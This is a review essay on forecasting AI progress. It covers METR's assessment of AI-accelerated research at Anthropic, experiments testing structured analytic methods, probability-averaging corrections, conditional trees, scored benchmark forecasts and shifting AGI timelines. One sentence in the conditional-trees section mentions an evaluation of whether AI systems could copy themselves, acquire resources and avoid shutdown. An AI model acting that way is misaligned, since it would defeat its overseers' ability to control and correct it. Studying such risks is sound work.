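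The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at 2. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic acknowledged in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" this standard. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. An estimate with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether a company is above or below 2, so the company has to decide whether to take the extra precautions when a doubling is plausible or wait until somebody has established it.

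### Was Todd's ranking wrong?

The later evidence favours AI-accelerated research, the explanation Todd had argued against most. AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research by a large factor in October, and a single unusually large training run can't explain why several later models kept up the pace. METR also ruled out faster compute growth, which counts against compute as the cause of the longer trend.

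It would still be unfair to call the ranking simply wrong. Todd was explaining one model's score over two months, while METR studied a year of progress and had three models that didn't exist when Todd wrote. Much of Mythos Preview's jump could have come from its size, even if AI sustained the growth afterwards. METR also didn't confirm the specific explanation Todd rejected, that AI had already tripled the pace by spring.

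Todd's reasoning was better than his ranking of the explanations might suggest. He asked whether the AI tools available while Anthropic was building Mythos Preview were good enough to explain it, and based on the evidence available in April, they weren't. He may have been wrong about what would come next, because productivity gains that were modest in spring seem to have grown quickly. But he recognized that the next models would be the best test.

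He also attached no probabilities to his four explanations, so nobody can score the ranking. The later evidence would count much more heavily against someone who gave faster AI-driven research a 1% chance than against someone who gave it 20%.

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That was probably too low, since METR's estimates imply a factor of 1.7 for AI alone, which is the fair comparison rather than the total of 1.9. The forecast could still be right, because METR's estimates are uncertain. If the true acceleration was only 1.3 and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be 1.24, inside Greenblatt's range. The forecast was also somewhat closer if Greenblatt meant an average for the whole year, since AI's contribution was growing.

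In April, Greenblatt had also written down what would change his mind. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* counts an uplift as fourfold only if Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour without them. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely, but wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it. Cotra's calculation suggests that Anthropic had passed that level by October. With simpler conversions, however, an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to an uplift of only 2.7 to 4, so forecasters can still disagree about whether even this carefully stated condition has been met.

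METR's report led other forecasters to change their predictions substantially. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called this much acceleration from AI "very unexpected". Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human team without AI. After the report, all of them forecast that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

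Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below half and thinks some people are overreacting. He again faults forecasters for not updating sooner, and asks whether they are really that sensitive to the exact points on the AECI graph. Some sensitivity was reasonable here, because the points from the unreleased models were the ones that distinguished a lasting change of pace from a single jump.

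Getting from a doubled pace to full automation in 2027 also requires assuming that the acceleration will compound. METR found no bottleneck that seemed likely to stop progress within twelve months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it isn't confident that it found them all.

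## Does ranking explanations in advance improve judgment? The experiments

Todd's ranking of explanations for Mythos Preview doesn't show whether ranking helps, because nobody knows what he would have predicted without it. Psychologists can test this by giving the same problem to people who use a method and people who don't. Most of the relevant experiments test analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), Heuer's table method.

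Surprisingly few experiments have tested this. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) found six and concluded that ACH does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgment overall. It may even do harm, although parts of the method might be useful.

### The first tests of ACH

In 2000 Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, published a comparison of ACH with less formal approaches. He gave intelligence analysts two problems, and ACH helped them find the correct answer to only one. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) therefore calls the result mixed, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes it as a significant advantage for ACH.

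Their own experiment tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) later published it in a journal under the same title. The participants were 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They had to explain a 1989 explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS *Iowa*. The possible explanations were that the crew had rammed the powder too hard, that friction had caused a spark, or that a sailor had planted a device.

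Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the three explanations after each round. Half filled in an ACH table as they read, while the others rated the evidence only at the end. The researchers then measured the correlation between participants' confidence in an explanation after one round and how strongly they thought the next round's evidence supported it. The correlation should be about zero for unbiased readers. It was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

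ACH did seem to help people with no experience of analysis. Their correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it, but the second figure comes from only five people. Among those with experience, the correlation was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that again could be due to chance. Since most AI forecasters have never worked as intelligence analysts, the result for beginners may be more relevant to them, but it needs testing on a much larger sample. The experiment also couldn't measure accuracy, because nobody has established what caused the explosion.

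### A trial with 50 British analysts

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes a larger trial that used a problem with a correct answer. The participants were 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation. Half were randomly assigned to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it on the problem. The other half worked on the same problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

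Analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda made up 5% of the region's population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. Analysts also learned which of 12 characteristics the man had, such as having a job or using social media, and how common each one was in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he is Conda, 31% that he is Dengo, 15% that he is Bango and 8% that he is Acanda.

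| Measure | ACH group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Considered all 12 characteristics | 92% | 68% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Average error in each probability | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Chose the correct tribe as most likely | 36% | 33% |

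ACH clearly made analysts more thorough and better at recognising useful evidence, but their answers were no better. The comparison group did better on both the sum and the average error, though neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference in error runs from 0.02 in ACH's favour to 0.11 against it, so ACH could still help a little on this kind of problem, but probably not much.

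In the comparison group, analysts who recognised the useful evidence also tended to give more accurate probabilities, but in the ACH group there was almost no such relationship. One possible reason better judgments about the evidence didn't lead to better answers is that ACH has analysts examine each piece of evidence carefully but then combines the results by counting inconsistencies, which discards much of what they have learned.

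ACH's neglect of priors was also harmful in this problem. Dividing each tribe's correct probability by its population share gives about 1.6 for the Acanda and 1.5 for the Conda, so the man's characteristics fit the two tribes about equally well. He is more likely to be Conda because there are six times as many Conda as Acanda.

Most of the ACH group didn't follow the method fully. Only 5 of the 25 based their choice on inconsistent evidence alone, as the course had taught them, and 19 combined it with consistent evidence. Nine of the 25 reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table. In the comparison group, all 16 analysts whose reasoning the researchers could check reached a conclusion that matched their reasoning.

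### Do other tasks give a different result?

Later experiments varied the people, the evidence and the layout of the table. In a 2019 experiment, Martha Whitesmith gave people an intelligence scenario and found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which they read the evidence (cited in Karvetski and Mandel, 2020, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*).

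Karvetski and Mandel also ran their own test, partly to answer the criticism that real evidence is vaguer than percentages about tribes. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. In each of six cases, participants learned that one answer was "likely" or "highly likely" according to a background check, and they received opinions from two informants of varying reliability. Participants had first stated the probability they attached to each of these descriptions, so the researchers could use Bayes' rule to calculate what each person's own assumptions implied.

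Both groups were too cautious. On average, their own assumptions implied a probability of about 83% for the favoured answer, but they gave it about 63%. ACH didn't reduce this caution, and people who used it were slightly less consistent. The six cases formed three pairs, and the evidence within each pair was the same except that it favoured opposite answers, so a consistent person would have given mirror-image probabilities. The average discrepancy was 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

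ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim from an informant who is as likely to be wrong as right shouldn't affect the odds, but users tended to score such a claim as evidence that it was true, and gave it about a third of the weight they gave to evidence they considered certain. A forecaster who enters an anonymous rumour about an AI company in a table should therefore ask whether it is informative enough to include.

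*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) describes another experiment, which compared ACH with a method that divides Bayes' rule into small steps. Neither method made people more accurate or helped them deal with related pieces of evidence, and ACH made their probabilities less coherent. According to Karvetski and Mandel, ACH users tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to notice. AI forecasters face the same problem with figures that share a source.

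The layout of the ACH table may also be a weakness. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 university students and staff a choice between two explanations. People who counted only supporting evidence would choose the first, while those who took account of contrary evidence would choose the second. With the usual layout, with explanations in columns, 62% chose the first. When the researchers put the explanations in rows, 39% did, possibly because readers could take in all the evidence about one explanation before moving to the next. Swapping rows and columns is easy, so forecasters could reasonably try it before anyone repeats the experiment.

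In a second study, Dhami and colleagues gave 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets problems of this kind in the usual ACH layout. Only 19% relied solely on supporting evidence, while 66% balanced supporting and contradicting evidence. Heuer designed ACH to correct a bias that most participants didn't show, which could be one reason it does so little for professionals.

### What supporters of ACH can reply

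Supporters of ACH can object that the tasks are artificial, because real analysts don't receive a complete list of explanations with exact percentages. The researchers reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. This reply is only partly convincing. The tribe problem gave analysts the four possible answers, so the trial couldn't measure any benefit from ACH's first step, in which a group lists the explanations.

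A second reply is that half a day of training is too short, and the analysts' failure to follow the method supports this. But the British trial used the organisation's normal course, so its results are a fair guide to what ACH does for a newly trained analyst. Sustained practice might produce better results, though nobody seems to have tested people who have used ACH correctly for years.

ACH may have benefits besides accuracy. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method for controversial issues because it leaves an audit trail that shows other people what an analyst considered. This seems an advantage over an unexplained opinion, but in the British trial more than a third of the ACH group reached conclusions that differed from their tables, so the trail didn't show how those analysts had decided.

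Heuer also thought that a shared table would help colleagues see exactly where they disagreed. There is little evidence either way. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment in which nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted in all nine groups and was stronger where members began with similar beliefs, but there was no comparison group without ACH. For AI forecasters who argue publicly about a jump in benchmark scores, finding exactly where they disagree may be more useful than a small gain in accuracy.

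### Making probabilities add up, and averaging them

Two simple corrections worked much better in the British trial than ACH did. The researchers applied both after the analysts had finished.

The first correction makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.60 to a one-off boost, 0.40 to a measurement fault and 0.50 to a lasting speed-up, and considers these the only possibilities. The total is 1.50, which is 0.50 too high. One method subtracts a third of the excess from each probability, which gives 0.43, 0.23 and 0.33. Another divides each probability by 1.50, which gives 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33. In the trial, the subtraction method reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, and division would have reduced it to 0.13.

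The second correction is to average several people's answers. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.30 for a lasting speed-up, and three forecasters say 0.10, 0.35 and 0.60. Their errors are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.30, which average 0.18. The mean of their forecasts is 0.35, which is off by only 0.05, because the low forecast partly cancels the high one. When the researchers adjusted the probabilities of all 50 analysts and then averaged them, the error fell to 0.09. Groups of two or three people achieved most of the gain from averaging.

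These improvements are less impressive than they look because the analysts were very inaccurate to begin with. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have had an average error of about 0.14, lower than the typical analyst's before any adjustment. Someone who ignored the man's characteristics and copied the population shares would have had an error of about 0.10, almost as low as that of the adjusted average of all 50 analysts. Much of the benefit came from pulling extreme answers towards the middle, and averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount.

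But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the four tribes more accurate, which it couldn't do for random numbers. The analysts collectively knew something that was hard to see in their individual answers. Karvetski and colleagues also found that adjusting and averaging greatly improved accuracy in the same experiment where the two structured methods failed.

Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If the three forecasters had said 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, their average error would have been 0.20, and so would the error of their mean. AI forecasters often read the same reports and know one another's opinions, so their errors probably cancel less than those of analysts working alone. To get the full benefit of averaging, they should write down their probabilities before discussing them.

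Prediction markets combine opinions through trading. Stastny and Lehner (2018) reported that a classified US intelligence market produced more accurate forecasts than ordinary analysis. Mandel (2019) thinks readers should be somewhat sceptical of that comparison, despite having recommended that intelligence agencies look closely at averaging and similar methods.

### Explaining an outcome and leaving one out

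Psychologists have separately studied some of the activities that ACH combines. One is explaining how an outcome could come about, which tends to make the outcome seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did.

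Lee Ross and colleagues found the same effect in 1977. They gave people a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide. People rated the event as more likely after explaining it, even when they knew it was hypothetical.

A forecaster who writes ten pages about how AI might speed up its own development, and one line about measurement error, could therefore become too confident in the speed-up without having learned anything. In experiments by Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995), explaining any plausible alternative outcome reduced this bias, even if the alternative wasn't the opposite of the outcome people had explained first. Explaining an implausible alternative had no such effect, so adding explanations that nobody believes is unlikely to help.

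People also give too little probability to explanations that aren't on the list. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree (a diagram of possible causes) for a car that wouldn't start. The full version had six named causes, such as a flat battery or a fuel problem, and a branch for "all other problems". People gave that last branch an average probability of about 8%.

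Another group saw a version without the starting system, the ignition system or vandalism. The first group had given those three causes a total of 39%, so the second group should have given "all other problems" about 47%. They gave it only 14% and spread the rest over the causes they could see. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

A list of explanations for a benchmark jump could mislead forecasters in the same way. If it doesn't mention that the developer may have changed its testing tools, few readers will allow for that under "other". One precaution is to ask somebody who hasn't seen the list to write a separate one. If the second list contains several plausible explanations that the first one lacks, the forecaster should give "other" a higher probability.

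Dividing an explanation into parts causes the opposite error. In the British trial, analysts gave probabilities that the man was friendly or hostile, and in both groups these added up to nearly 1. When the same analysts judged the four tribes separately, the total rose to more than 1.5. A forecaster who lists "better algorithms", "AI doing the research" and "more researchers" as separate causes of a lasting speed-up may likewise give the three more total probability than a single entry would have received. Forecasters can check for this by estimating the probability of the broad explanation first and then dividing it among the parts.

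### Considering the opposite, and training in probability

Telling people to consider the opposite has better experimental support than ACH. Dhami and colleagues recommend it as an alternative, citing a 1984 study in which Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had people read research on whether the death penalty deters murder. The psychologists asked some of them whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result. This reduced the tendency to dismiss unwelcome findings, but telling people to be fair and unbiased did not.

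The question is easy to apply to AI. A forecaster who dismisses a high score because the test had only 14 tasks in some range should ask whether they would have dismissed a low score for the same reason. The 1984 study measured bias rather than the accuracy of forecasts, but a forecaster who judges high and low scores by different standards will give some of them the wrong weight.

Brief instruction in probability can also help. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, taught 43 analysts to draw trees of whole numbers instead of working with percentages. A forecaster could similarly picture 100 AI companies that have each released a surprisingly good model, including 20 that have really sped up. If 14 of those 20 and 12 of the other 80 then release another model above trend, 26 companies have a good follow-up, and 14 of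 them (54%) have really sped up.

According to Karvetski and Mandel, only 53% of the analysts consistently chose the answer they themselves rated more probable before the instruction, and 83% did afterward. That is a large improvement in coherence, but the problems included all the necessary numbers, while people forecasting AI progress have to estimate theirs.

The best evidence that training improves real forecasts comes from a tournament that the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock (2016) compared forecasters randomly chosen to take a training module of an hour or less with others who hadn't taken it. The module's advice included starting from base rates, averaging different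 estimates and avoiding overconfidence.

The trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate in each of the four years, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.8, that forecast scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. An improvement of 6% to 11% would lower an average score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19. The gain was modest, but it lasted for months after a very short course, and the questions were about real events whose outcomes nobody knew.

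The module taught many things at once, so we can't tell from the tournament how much any single habit contributed. The tournament wasn't a test of ranking explanations. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, also credit better selection of forecasters, better algorithms, and scales that let people express finer differences in uncertainty.

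### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method closer to what AI forecasters need. It begins with a question about the distant future, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Experts then suggest nearer events that would change their answer, and estimate in advance what probability they would give the original outcome if each event happened and if it didn't. These events and estimates form a conditional tree.

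Here is an example with invented numbers. A forecaster gives a 0.20 probability to the full automation of AI research within two years. An indicator has a 0.30 chance of occurring in the next six months, and the forecaster would then move to 0.45. The probability if the indicator doesn't occur isn't a free choice, because the two possible answers have to average to the present one:

0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × x = 0.20

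This gives x = 0.09. If the forecaster had planned to stay near 0.20 when nothing happened, their estimates would be inconsistent, because anyone who would become much more worried after an alarming result has to become somewhat less worried if it doesn't arrive.

Forecasters can also use the tree to decide which indicators to watch. The indicator above has a 0.30 probability of moving the forecast by 0.25 and a 0.70 probability of moving it by 0.11, for an expected movement of 0.15. A more dramatic indicator might move the forecast to 0.90 but have only a 0.02 chance of occurring, which makes its expected movement about 0.03. Forecasters may therefore find an indicator exciting to discuss even though it deserves little of their attention.

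In a 2024 study, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues at the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and produced 75 questions in this way. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their forecasts of extinction from AI. By this measure, the average question was about nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

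This is good evidence that interviews of this kind can produce more relevant indicators, but not yet that they make forecasts more accurate, because the measure of information relies on people's predictions of how they would react. When the event occurs, they may revise their forecasts less than they expected, or find a reason why it doesn't count. The panel was also small, with only eight people.

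Another of the institute's projects suggests that even good indicators may resolve little disagreement. People who were very worried about AI and people who were sceptical worked together to find short-term questions whose answers would bring their views closer. The best question they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close the gap between the two groups by only about 5%. If people's disagreement rests mostly on beliefs that no event in the next few years can test, listing and ranking explanations won't do much to reduce it.

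### How far the results apply to AI signals

The biases themselves probably carry over to AI forecasting. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a book chapter on how the order of evidence affects judgment, finds no compelling evidence that order effects or confirmation bias work differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere, and there is no obvious reason why people who study benchmark scores would be exempt.

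It is harder to know whether the remedies carry over to AI forecasting. The tribe problem had a fixed list of possible answers, exact priors and a correct answer that the researchers could calculate. Someone explaining a jump in AI scores has none of these. ACH's neglect of priors is therefore less damaging, since nobody has reliable priors to use, and searching for missing explanations is more valuable. But vague evidence leaves more room for inconsistent scoring, which was already a problem in the simpler tribe task.

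These experiments also didn't test ranking in advance. Participants scored explanations after seeing the evidence, whereas an AI forecaster would ideally state beforehand what each explanation predicts. The British trial came closest, because ACH required analysts to name future observations that could change their conclusion. Eighteen of the 25 analysts named at least one, for a total of 68. Of these observations, 22 would have supported the analyst's conclusion, 19 would have counted against it, and 27 could have done either, depending on the result.

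No published experiment seems to have tested advance ranking on AI forecasts directly. Before a new model comes out, researchers could ask randomly chosen forecasters to assign probabilities to explanations and to the results each explanation predicts, and ask the others only to forecast the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the accuracy gap in the British trial, they would need about 80 people in each group, compared with 25 in that trial. They would also need many questions about different companies and tests, because a single surprising model could make one group look better by luck.

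## How well forecasters have read the signs of AI progress

No experiment has tested these methods on AI forecasts, so the next best evidence is forecasters' track record, which is limited. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and the forecasts that attract the most attention, such as the year AGI will arrive, won't resolve for some time. But forecasters have also predicted benchmark scores, revenue and risk ratings one to three years ahead, and some of those predictions can now be checked.

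### How to score a forecast

The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the average squared error, which the tournament on training used. Someone who gives 0.7 to an event that happens and 0.2 to one that doesn't has errors of 0.3 and 0.2, and scores (0.09 + 0.04) / 2, or 0.065. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who knows nothing can get 0.25 by answering 0.5 to every question. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5 on a leaderboard run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

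Forecasters are calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time and their 80% ranges contain the true value about 80% of the time. Calibration alone isn't very useful. If half of all questions resolve "yes", someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular question. The Brier score penalises this, but it also depends on how hard the questions are. Sempere cites a study in which experts predicted slow changes in world politics 25 years ahead and scored 0.07, where 0 is perfect. If only 7% of those changes happened, someone who said "no" every time would also have scored 0.07.

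A forecast of a distant date can't be scored for years, and even then the score reveals little about the forecaster's skill. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and another gives 10%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, that outcome was 1.8 times as probable on the second view (0.9 / 0.5), which is weak evidence about who reasons better. Sempere points out that forecasters also can't get better at such questions through practice, because they so rarely get to check an answer and try again.

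Scores are even less useful for judging forecasts of rare events. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. For decades, a forecaster who says 0% will usually appear to predict better than one who says 2%. Even after the catastrophe happens, their Brier scores barely differ. Over 49 years without the catastrophe and one with it, the forecaster who said 2% averages 0.0196 and the one who said 0% averages 0.0200. Someone who always expects the AI trend to continue has a similar advantage until the trend breaks.

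Some forecasts may never resolve. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives dates conditional on AI companies going as fast as is technically feasible. If the companies deliberately slow down, nobody will be able to say whether those dates were right.

### The forecasts for 2025

The best record of scored forecasts comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. It asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their answers with what happened. The respondents were mostly junior, and half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

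| Quantity | Value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
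| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecaster did well on benchmarks. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. The biggest error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

The errors were larger outside the benchmarks, and they went in both directions. The median forecast for public concern was about three times too high, while the median forecast for revenue was about half the true figure. About half of the revenue error (on a logarithmic scale) may have come from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion, 1.36 times the figure respondents saw. The rest of the error came from growth that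 was faster than forecast. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the stated starting figure, but it grew to about 4.8 times its actual level at the end of 2024.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave 60% to an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, and nearly two thirds of that score came from the weapons question. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, which Epoch AI thinks was right. But OpenAI's definition also covered helping people with only basic training to create a threat, and models improved more at this than respondents expected.

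About a third of the respondents also gave 80% ranges. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of those ranges contained the result, close to the ideal 80%. This is less impressive than it looks because everyone answered the same five questions, so one surprising result could have made hundreds of ranges miss at once. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance. A year of benchmark scores therefore did little to show whose timeline was right. One reason is that people with long timelines don't necessarily expect slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades and disagrees with Lifland mainly about how much benchmark progress means.

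Forecasts made further ahead have done much worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts predicted, among other things, AI results up to 2025. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. Skill at predicting politics evidently didn't transfer well to AI. Comparing these forecasts with the AI Digest survey is unfair, though, because its respondents had seen ChatGPT and the first reasoning models and were predicting only one year ahead.

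### The expert panel and the first results for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, has few resolved forecasts so far, but one of its unresolved forecasts already looks too low. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May panelists predicted how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced a stronger successor soon afterwards, so the year-end figure will almost certainly be above both medians.

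The panel seems to have used the wrong trend. It predicted a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months. That is one doubling every seven months, which was METR's rate before 2024. If panelists had used the four-month doubling seen since then, they would have predicted more than six hours.

The same survey contains the most recent large set of forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. Newspapers tend to leave out that assumption, but it changes the odds because both groups put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s.

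The definition is also demanding, since the AI has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Strictly, panelists were predicting when most of the panel would agree that this had happened. Such questions are easy to misread. A forecaster who expects a quarter of the panel to call progress "rapid" hasn't given rapid progress a 25% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its post *Introducing LEAP* after a reader pointed out an error of this kind.

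### How timelines moved in 2025 and 2026

Predicted dates for AGI moved later during 2025 and earlier again during 2026. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that people were pessimistic in October 2025. Users found AI agents too unreliable, and the public thought GPT-5 was a flop, although it was on trend. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and programmers began handing whole projects to it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, who had said in October that agents would take a decade to work, reversed that opinion within two months.

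The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in the same way. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI companies automate their own research during 2027. By the end of 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, expected later dates, and Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as proof that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027". The group's later revisions concern two milestones. The stronger one is the superhuman AI researcher, described earlier. The other is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

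| Date | Main signs | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | METR's revised time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| July 2026 | Useful agents, revenue, Mythos Preview, cheaper long reasoning | Wiblin: AGI about one year sooner |
| August 2026 | New estimates of uplift and revenue | AI Futures Project: slightly sooner |
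| November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic | Superhuman AI researcher: Kokotajlo from a 50% chance before 2029 to probably in 2027 |

Wiblin's account is useful because it lists how each sign affected his timeline. Five signs shortened it, including the speed-up that Anthropic reported from using its own models. AI's continued trouble with messy work lengthened it. The growth of METR's time horizons, which many people found alarming, didn't change it because he had expected that growth. He was unsure whether a mathematical result from OpenAI should shorten or lengthen it.

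The LEAP panel changed its views less. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, nine months apart, the experts' average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology as important as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Telling a justified revision from an overreaction

A forecaster who has used the available evidence properly shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecast will move next. If they expect to be more worried next month, they already have a reason to be more worried today. The conditional tree followed the same rule.

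In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this into a test. Write p for the probability of some event, and add up the squares of all the changes in p over time. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule,

expected total of squared changes = starting p × (1 − p) − expected final p × (1 − p)

The last term is zero once the question resolves, so someone who starts at 0.5 should have a total of 0.25 on average. A forecaster who goes from 0.5 to 1 in five steps of 0.1 has a total of 0.05, which suggests slow reactions, since each step could have been predicted from the one before. A forecaster who goes from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.5 and then 1 has a total of 0.75, which suggests chasing noise. Either path can occur by luck, so the test needs many questions.

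Uncertainty should therefore shrink on average as data arrive. AI Futures Project told a reader the same about its own model, but added that uncertainty could grow if timelines turned out longer, because the remaining possibilities would be spread over more years.

The test applies to the probability of a fixed event, but most published timelines are median dates, which behave differently. A forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance in each year that it hasn't yet arrived will always have a median about three years away. Every year without AGI pushes that date back by a year, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. Some of the lengthening of timelines in 2025 may have happened this way. When a median moves earlier, the remaining wait shrinks by more than the date moves, because time has also passed. Kokotajlo's April revision cut the remaining wait for an automated coder from about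 four years to little more than two.

AI researchers seem to react slowly to signs of progress. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys a year apart, the median predicted date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Estimates from other methods also moved earlier. However, different people answered each survey, and a single shock, such as the success of ChatGPT, could have moved all the estimates at once. Still, the 2022 tournament and the LEAP forecast of time horizons also underestimated progress, so people who rely on these groups should probably expect them to recognise it a little late.

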